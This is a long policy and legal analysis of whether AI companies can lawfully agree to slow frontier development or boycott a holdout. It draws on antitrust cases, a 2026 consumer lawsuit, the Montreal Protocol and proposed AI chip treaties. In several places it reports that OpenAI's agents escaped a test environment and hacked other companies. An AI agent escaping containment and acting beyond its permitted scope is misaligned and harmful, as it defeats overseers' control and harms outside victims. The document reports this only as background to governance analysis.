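OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to stop other companies from copying their models. In 2026 they began to discuss slowing the development of their own models. A slowdown is much harder for competitors to agree on, and such an agreement may be illegal. If they also shunned a developer that did not slow down, they would also face the law on group boycotts.

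### What the companies proposed

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and wrote that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

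On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

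Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to follow, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. But the first step, letting evaluators in, doesn't slow anyone down. The companies would give up much more under the second step.

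At the end of September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI development, in particular to prevent AI from fully taking over the design of its successors. Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals.

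### Slowing down together or shunning a holdout

These are mainly plans for companies to slow down together, not to shun a company that refuses. Amodei would have governments deal with a holdout through legislation. In his September essay, he calls on governments to make other frontier developers accept evaluators, and in his November essay he proposes writing that duty into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from claims for the harm it causes.

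Altman has come closest to proposing an exclusion pact. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan for an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Hassabis prefers a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for review voluntarily at first, but approval could later become a condition of entering the market. Either body could exclude a holdout, but a government would lead or oversee it.

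Amodei supports one existing exclusion, the chip controls on China, and also wants China to cooperate on safety. Those aims are hard to combine because the controls don't reward Chinese developers for becoming more careful.

### What developers could withhold

Suppose the other frontier developers decided to shun a holdout that already had good models of its own.

| What members withhold | Likely harm to the holdout | Side effect |
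|---|---|---|
| Access to their models | Small, since it can use its own | Members lose sales |
| Safety research | Small in the short run | The holdout's models may become more dangerous |
| Warnings about attacks and misuse | Moderate | Attackers may use the holdout to reach others |
| Skilled staff | Potentially large | Employees, not companies, decide where to work |
| A place in joint lobbying | Small | The holdout lobbies against the members |

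The members would struggle to contain a rival this way. The rival's engineers might miss a competitor's coding tool, but they could use their own company's model or a free open-weight one. Ordinary software companies and countries with no frontier developer have more to lose, so Altman's forum would have more power over them than over a holdout like this one.

Withholding safety research or threat warnings could make the holdout more dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of the pact. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into at least two outside companies in July. If a pact member saw such agents targeting the holdout's computers, it would have good reason to warn the holdout, because the agents could use those computers to attack others.

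Staff offer more leverage. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Researchers who avoid careless developers deprive them of scarce talent. But a pact in which members refused to hire the holdout's employees would help the holdout keep its staff, because they would have fewer places to go. It would also be legally dangerous. In 2010 the US Justice Department forced Google, Apple and four other companies to end agreements not to recruit each other's staff.

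Google could do more damage to a holdout than the other developers could, because it also rents out computing power. It could cut off a holdout that depended on its cloud, and SpaceX could do the same with its smaller cloud business. Including their data centres would give a pact much greater coverage but also increase the legal risk.

### How American courts treat group boycotts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with anyone, but companies that agree to refuse together may break the law. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits and harms to competition. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Four Supreme Court cases show how courts might treat an exclusion pact.

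In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), makers of women's clothing agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild's members sold more than 60% of the more expensive garments, so shops had good reason to obey. About 12,000 shops signed up, more than half of them only because of the threat. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. Such measures keep members in a pact, but the Court held the whole arrangement unlawful. It refused to consider whether the guild needed the boycott to stop copying.

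In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop accused a department store next door of persuading manufacturers such as General Electric and RCA not to supply it. The defendants replied that the public had lost nothing, because hundreds of other shops nearby sold the same goods. The Court held that a group boycott could be illegal even if its victim was too small to matter to the economy. Members of a pact against an AI start-up therefore couldn't defend themselves just by showing that customers still had plenty of other models.

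The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops bought goods through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost a rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year as a member. The Court would not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal ("per se") unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that its competitors needed. By this reasoning, AI companies could probably expel a developer from a research club for breaking its safety rules, as long as the developer could compete without the club.

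*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is the strongest precedent against the argument that a good cause makes a group boycott legal. In September 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay from $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. Within about two weeks, the city agreed to pay $35 for both. Better pay might well have improved the defence of poor clients, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se because competitors had jointly refused to work in order to raise their own fees.

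The law is thus more likely to condemn an exclusion that could hurt its target enough to force a change. Dropping a holdout from a research club would probably be legal but achieve little. If the main suppliers of computing power jointly refused to sell to the holdout, they could achieve a great deal, but their refusal would look much more like the boycotts in *Fashion Originators' Guild* and *Klor's*.

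### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal even if they boycott nobody. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, and Felstead argues that courts might see a coordinated pause as such an agreement. If the companies then boycotted a developer that refused to slow down, both the boycott and the agreement it enforced would be legally suspect.

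Competitors have tried the safety argument before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not override that choice by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

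Felstead suggests that frontier AI might be different because an accident could be catastrophic and mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause that began only when a model failed a safety test. But the companies would have to take the legal risk before they knew how the court would rule. Judges would also have a reason to be suspicious, because in the race model punishers gain from slowing a rival even when the risk is low.

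A lawsuit by the excluded developer could cost members far more than they gain from the pact. Suppose a boycott costs the developer $2 billion in profit. Under the Sherman Act, it could claim triple that amount and try to collect the full $6 billion from any one member. If members put the chance of losing at 30%, each might face an expected cost of up to $1.8 billion. This expected cost is part of *R*, the cost that outsiders impose on a member for belonging. Banks and asset managers left their climate alliances under much vaguer legal threats.

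### Lawful routes

Companies can ask the government to impose the rules they want. The Supreme Court has protected such petitioning since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), even when the petitioners hope to hurt a competitor. The companies could therefore jointly lobby for a law requiring holdouts to accept evaluators. But this protection doesn't cover a boycott used to pressure the government. The Washington lawyers also wanted the city to change its rules, but they broke the law by jointly refusing work until it did.

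A second route is to set standards through an independent body. This is legally safer if developers can choose whether to follow the standard and the body applies it fairly. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association had refused to give a new burner its seal of approval, and gas companies would not supply gas to people who used it. The maker alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests, and the Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Cloud providers that refused to serve any developer without an industry safety certificate would take a similar legal risk.

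Companies can also ask the authorities about a plan in advance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it would challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. Neither the letter nor the opinion stops customers, competitors or state attorneys general from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

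A statute would be safest. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. The statute would also bind companies that refused to join a pact, so the others would have less need for a boycott. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

European Union law raises many of the same problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The last condition would be difficult to meet if nearly every frontier developer joined. In 2021 the European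 Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that cuts pollution, whereas AI companies want time for safety. But the case shows that the Commission will punish competitors for agreeing to limit technical development.

### The September lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that this would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions.

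The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies only on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

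The plaintiffs want triple damages, an order to stop the alleged agreement and a jury trial. They have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives thought slowing down was wise. Companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace, and a promise to admit evaluators doesn't delay any product. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement made their subscriptions worth less.

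The suit may still discourage cooperation, because it shows that companies can be sued for publicly discussing a slowdown. Since a Section 1 violation requires an agreement, companies have good reason to describe each step as their own decision. Both of Amodei's essays call Anthropic's commitment to evaluators "unilateral", which is also the legally safer description.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, but do object to them reaching their own agreement first.

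### The dispute over an exemption

Fear of antitrust law discouraged cooperation before the suit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside AI companies that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

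The government's first reactions were hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. The administration also accused the companies of wanting to protect themselves from competitors, which Law360's headline calls "moat-digging." Critics of big business were hostile too, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

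In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials could trade competition for safety, they might also trade it for many other social and economic goals. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the experts gave the AI companies little support.

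The critics' suspicion is reasonable, because the largest developers would benefit from a slowdown that also held back smaller rivals. But guidance may not be enough for an agreement that limits the pace of development, because the authorities can promise not to sue but can't change the Sherman Act or stop anyone else from suing. A narrow statute with a public regulator would address both concerns better than an exemption that let the companies write the rules.

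### Would members notice a defection and respond?

AI companies have retreated from promises they made individually. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks. The assessment's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter safety, but Anthropic, at least, did publicly drop its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

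Some pledges openly depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that keeps a demanding promise alone may just lose customers. But it means other companies may copy a defection, and a single careless release could loosen the rules across the industry.

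Outsiders have sometimes noticed possible breaches that had no agreed penalty. Sixty British politicians accused Google in 2025 of breaking a pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied breaking the pledge and kept selling the model.

A company that secretly breaks an agreed slowdown could gain a significant lead within months. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. If the members agree to progress at half that speed and one secretly continues at the full rate, after four months its models can handle tasks twice as long as before, while the others' models can handle tasks only 1.41 times as long. The defector then has a 41% lead in task length, and its AI may already be helping to extend that lead.

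Embedded evaluators are meant to catch this early. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent without a government behind them. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them may soon want jobs at the company, while those it pays well may not want to offend it. Bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent, work inside banks because the law requires it, and their supervision can lead to large fines. Karpf also cites the criticism that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That weakens evaluators as a check, but rivals would probably notice if a member suddenly threw them out.

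Under Anthropic's conditional offer, the natural response to a breach would be for the other members to speed up again. That would remove the defector's advantage but also end the slowdown, so members might ignore a small breach. To punish only the defector, they would need fines or a boycott. But Felstead points out that rules on verification and penalties also help to prove that competitors made an illegal agreement. Members may therefore be unable to write an agreement that is both legally safe and specific enough to enforce.

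Companies can still slow down alone for a while. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in, and Anthropic accepted its six-week delay without asking rivals to match it. These decisions contradict the strongest version of the claim that no developer can slow down first. But both pauses were temporary, and companies may not be willing to accept a delay as long as a year.

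## Treaties that bar trade with outsiders, from ozone to AI

Governments can agree on penalties that would expose competing companies to antitrust suits if the companies agreed on them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars its members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Several proposed AI agreements would also withhold trade from outsiders, so it matters whether the ban caused countries to join the protocol.

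### What the ozone treaty forbids

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and useful in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. A country that kept making them would keep the profit while the whole world shared the damage, and it could take customers from the countries that had stopped.

Article 4 of the protocol dealt with this in steps.

| Date | Members' trade with non-parties |
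|---|---|
| January 1990 | No imports of CFCs or halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) |
| January 1993 | No exports of them either |
| May 1993 | No imports of listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners |
| Considered in 1993 | A ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs |

The members decided that the last step wasn't feasible, because a finished circuit board carries no trace of the solvent that cleaned it. They also promised to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs. But they could trade with a country that hadn't joined if they agreed that it was following the treaty's rules and had supplied data to show it.

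Poorer countries received more time and, later, money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for switching to other chemicals. It started with up to $240 million for three years, a third of which depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

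### When joining becomes the best reply

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that without the trade ban, each country would have done best by letting others make the cuts, and that the ban made a country's best choice depend on how many others had joined.

Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs each country 10 and gives its own citizens protection worth 2, a net loss of 8. Each country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins the treaty, so those benefits don't affect its choice. A country gains 0.2 from trading the affected goods with each partner, and the treaty stops this trade between members and outsiders. If *k* of the other 100 countries have joined, joining is worth 0.2*k* − 8 and staying out is worth 0.2(100 − *k*).

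| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 |
| 70 | 6 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 12 | 0 |

A country does better inside the treaty only if more than 70 other countries have joined. Below that tipping point, it does better outside, even though its own cuts would protect its citizens. For a country that cared nothing about the ozone layer, the tipping point would be 75.

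The treaty had two features that help a group past such a tipping point. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early joiners did not have to give up trade while they waited for the rest. The fund also lowered the tipping point. If it pays 6 of the 10 in the example, a country does better inside once just 55 others have joined.

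The threat also has to be credible, since a ban on trade hurts both sides. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry it out, because if they had kept trading with outsiders, CFC production could have moved abroad and undone their cuts. In the example, a member that would lose 0.2 by cutting off an outsider might lose more if it kept trading and the outsider took its factories' customers.

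### Cheap substitutes as a rival explanation

The main rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to give up. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It would gain that much even if no other country acted, so it didn't need the threat of a trade ban to make the cuts. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty required it, which suggests that they would have made some of the required cuts without it.

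This explains the rich countries better than the poor ones. China and India expected to sell millions of refrigerators to people who had never owned one, and replacing CFCs would raise the price. They stayed out while the treaty had a trade ban but no fund, and joined once it had both. The fund probably mattered more to them than the ban, since they had large home markets. South Korea, which joined in 1992, depended far more on exporting electronics and cars, and writers on the treaty often cite it as a country that joined because of the ban.

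Members rarely had to use the ban against a country that had refused to join the treaty. This fits Barrett's argument, and Drezner likewise expects the most effective sanctions to end at the threat stage. But the ban would also have gone unused if countries had been willing to join without it. Members did restrict trade by Russia, which belonged to the treaty. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few former Soviet neighbours, and foreign donors later paid to close its factories.

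The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. From 2033, it will bar trade in them with countries outside the amendment. American manufacturers, who had newer chemicals to sell, urged the Senate to ratify it, partly because they feared losing export markets. The Senate did so in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The threat of lost trade and the availability of substitutes seem to have worked together there too, and a ban is much easier to accept when complying costs little.

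### Nordhaus's climate club

Cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. A tariff based on each product's carbon content would be too weak, because much of a country's carbon comes from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own homes.

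Nordhaus tested the idea for climate agreements in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff on non-members, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, full participation required a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

Participation falls so quickly because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price. Suppose a country sells $100 billion of goods a year to members, so a 3% tariff costs it about $3 billion. If a carbon price of $25 costs it $2 billion, it should join. Doubling the price makes it cut roughly twice as much, at twice the average cost per ton, so its cost rises to $8 billion. The club would then need a tariff of more than 8% to make joining worthwhile.

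No full climate club exists. World Trade Organization rules forbid members, with some exceptions, from charging one country higher tariffs than another. Nordhaus's model also leaves out retaliation by outsiders, but a large exporter would almost certainly retaliate. The official Climate Club that a group of countries launched in 2022 imposes no penalty on outsiders. The European Union has gone further with a charge on the carbon content of imports such as steel and cement, which took full effect in 2026. But the charge mainly protects European producers from cheaper, dirtier rivals, and an exporter can pay it without its government adopting any climate policy.

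### Four proposals for AI

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, outlined a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, and members would sell the best chips only to countries that met them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects.

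The newest proposal is a bargaining strategy rather than a treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal.

| Proposal | Target | What members withhold | How members check | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
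| Secure Chips Agreement | States that don't meet the agency's standards | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the machines that make them | Chip registry, random audits, features built into chips | Adopt the standards and show compliance |
| Superintelligence treaty | All non-parties | AI chips and chipmaking machines; other advanced chips need permission | Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres, surprise inspections | Join and stop large training runs |
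| Certification | Jurisdictions with inadequate AI rules | A market for goods made with AI, and possibly chips | The organisation reviews each state's rules and oversight | Bring the rules up to standard |
| Throttling | China | Most obviously chips and computing power | Whatever checks the two sides negotiate | Agree to a mutual slowdown |

Belfield's agreement would need active support from only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A basic registry could start with reports from six companies. Later, chips might prove their location by answering a coded signal within a set time, since a chip smuggled to a more distant country would answer late. Excluded countries could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

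The superintelligence treaty has the strictest clause on outsiders. Under Article VI, officials would approve sales of AI chips between members unless there was a reason not to, and deny sales to non-parties unless there was a reason to allow them. Because a country might join, build factories and then leave, even members would need the consent of both the United States and China, the first two members of the governing council, to buy chipmaking machines.

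The treaty would also require permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the main chips in phones and laptops. This could pressure countries with no AI industry, much as the ozone treaty's ban on refrigerators affected countries that made no CFCs. Outsiders could still rent chips in monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could block that too.

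Trager and colleagues would bar imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. A country might also lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce these import and export restrictions, which would be a strong secondary penalty. One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national income when a country went on its "grey list". Banks and investors carried out most of this exclusion on their own.

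The import ban would face the same problem that stopped the last step of Article 4. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used AI to design a pump, and soon almost every company may use AI for something. Certifying chip buyers would be simpler, but certifiers would have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore prohibit certain uses or capabilities, while other jurisdictions allow them under conditions. An agreement written for one approach would not fully suit countries that take the other.

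### Substitutes that help the outsider

Replacements for CFCs made it easier for countries to stop damaging the ozone layer, but replacements for imported chips make it easier for an excluded country to continue developing dangerous AI. The equivalent of a CFC replacement would be a safer kind of AI that was nearly as profitable as the dangerous kind, and developers can't yet count on having one.

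China already has partial substitutes for imported chips. Tech Policy Press reports that SMIC, its leading chipmaker, produces 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines and has reportedly made 5-nanometre ones, though at high cost and with many defects. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's own new lithography tools are not ready for production, but that continued servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up their development. Members of a chip pact could close this gap in the existing controls by withdrawing those services.

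Better training methods can also substitute for more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their proposed treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, about five H100s could do the work of 16 after a year, and two could after two years. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes training much more efficient, a far more intrusive rule than any in the ozone treaty. Enforcing the ban against outsiders would be even harder, because border controls can't stop a method from spreading.

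### Paying countries to join

Belfield's proposed agency would both police AI and promote access to it, and Scher and colleagues' proposal would offer members security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. These benefits could attract a country that wants AI for its hospitals but could not realistically build a frontier model. Like the ozone treaty's poorer members, such a country would give up very little by joining.

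A country with a frontier developer would give up much more. The ozone fund's first budget, unadjusted for inflation, was about what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in just over two days. No one can say what it would cost to compensate a government that expects superintelligent AI to bring it economic or military dominance. Such a government might value shared access to the best existing models more than cash, but its rivals would have to give up some of their advantage to provide it.

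### Checking what members do

The diplomats who negotiated the ozone treaty could rely mostly on governments' own reports because scientists can measure CFCs that escape into the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other measurements soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way because it leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

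Inspectors would have to look for chips and data centres instead. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. The treaty sets its limit lower, at 16, because small clusters can still train models given enough time. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the amount of training compute that requires approval, and two years to reach the amount the treaty forbids.

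Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras now, with existing technology, but that most of the less intrusive methods would need years of development. They add that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so a trade ban could help members watch each other as well as punish outsiders.

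It also matters who verifies compliance. A registry run by American companies and their allies might satisfy the United States, but China would have little reason to trust it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a treaty inspectorate and a domestic regulator need substantially different things from chip technology. For this reason, the superintelligence treaty lets the United States and China each verify compliance for themselves, and has inspectors from both countries approve medium-sized training runs in person.

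### An outsider with leverage of its own

No country outside the ozone treaty controlled something its members urgently needed, whereas the members of an AI pact that excluded China would still need its rare earths. The rare-earth disputes of 2025 showed that China could use this dependence to win concessions on chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* adds that several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, earned more revenue in China than in the United States. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was already reshaping American policy.

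A wider trade threat would put more pressure on China but cost more to carry out. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would lose the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. Barrett argues that members of the ozone treaty could credibly threaten to cut off trade with outsiders because doing so protected the members' own interests. Withholding AI chips meets that condition if the United States thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. Refusing to trade in clothes or furniture doesn't, so China might reasonably doubt that threat.

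### A club without China

The obvious objection to an AI club of American allies is that it leaves out China, the second-largest AI power and the country most capable of ignoring it. Members would accept limits while China continued without them, and the club would mostly regulate countries that already agreed with it. The tipping-point argument also assumes that outsiders lose a lot by trading only with each other, but China has a huge home market, and other holdouts could buy its chips and models.

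Belfield concedes that including China could reduce the risk that countries undercut each other on safety. But he expects China to be absent at first because of general hostility, Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that the controls exist anyway, and a Secure Chips Agreement would at least show China a way out of them. That offer was better in 2024, when China had no other way out, than after January 2026, when the United States began to consider selling H200s without asking for any safety measures in return. China could now see the agreement as adding a condition to chip sales it might get without one.

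An AI club also differs from the ozone treaty, which threatened countries with the loss of trade they still had. American controls already deny China the best chips, so a club can't gain much by threatening to deny them again. Its remaining leverage comes from less advanced chips, rented computing power, servicing of machines and an offer to lift the existing controls. That offer is worth less if Beijing keeps telling companies to buy domestic chips.

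Scher and colleagues avoid the objection by making China a founder. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up, and the two together should be able to bring in or hold back almost everyone else. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. The trade clause is also least useful against the two countries that matter most, because each founder could veto the council's decisions and, if one left, the other members would be trying to deny chips to a superpower.

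They also admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with small steps such as transparency. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) likewise considered a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Before the two countries' AI talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust.

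Goldstein and Salib try to create that self-interest with a threat. They had previously called for international collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) and for a shared laboratory in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They answer the objection by arguing that pressure should aim at a deal China could accept as an equal, because it has no reason to sign one that keeps it behind.

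Suppose China values its position at 100 if both countries race freely, 60 if the United States throttles it and 80 under a mutual slowdown. China would accept the slowdown only if the United States threatened to throttle it otherwise. But if China expects the throttling to continue after it signs, signing might leave it with only 50, and it would do better to refuse. The United States therefore has to credibly promise both to throttle China if it refuses and to stop if it agrees.

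American policy has made both hard to believe. In four years the government has tightened, loosened and retightened its chip controls, sometimes in exchange for money or magnets. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, but considers a middle path more likely than either. Pressure can also spoil the talks it is meant to help. In July, analysts warned that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping (Yang, 2026, *Will Donald Trump’s China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*).
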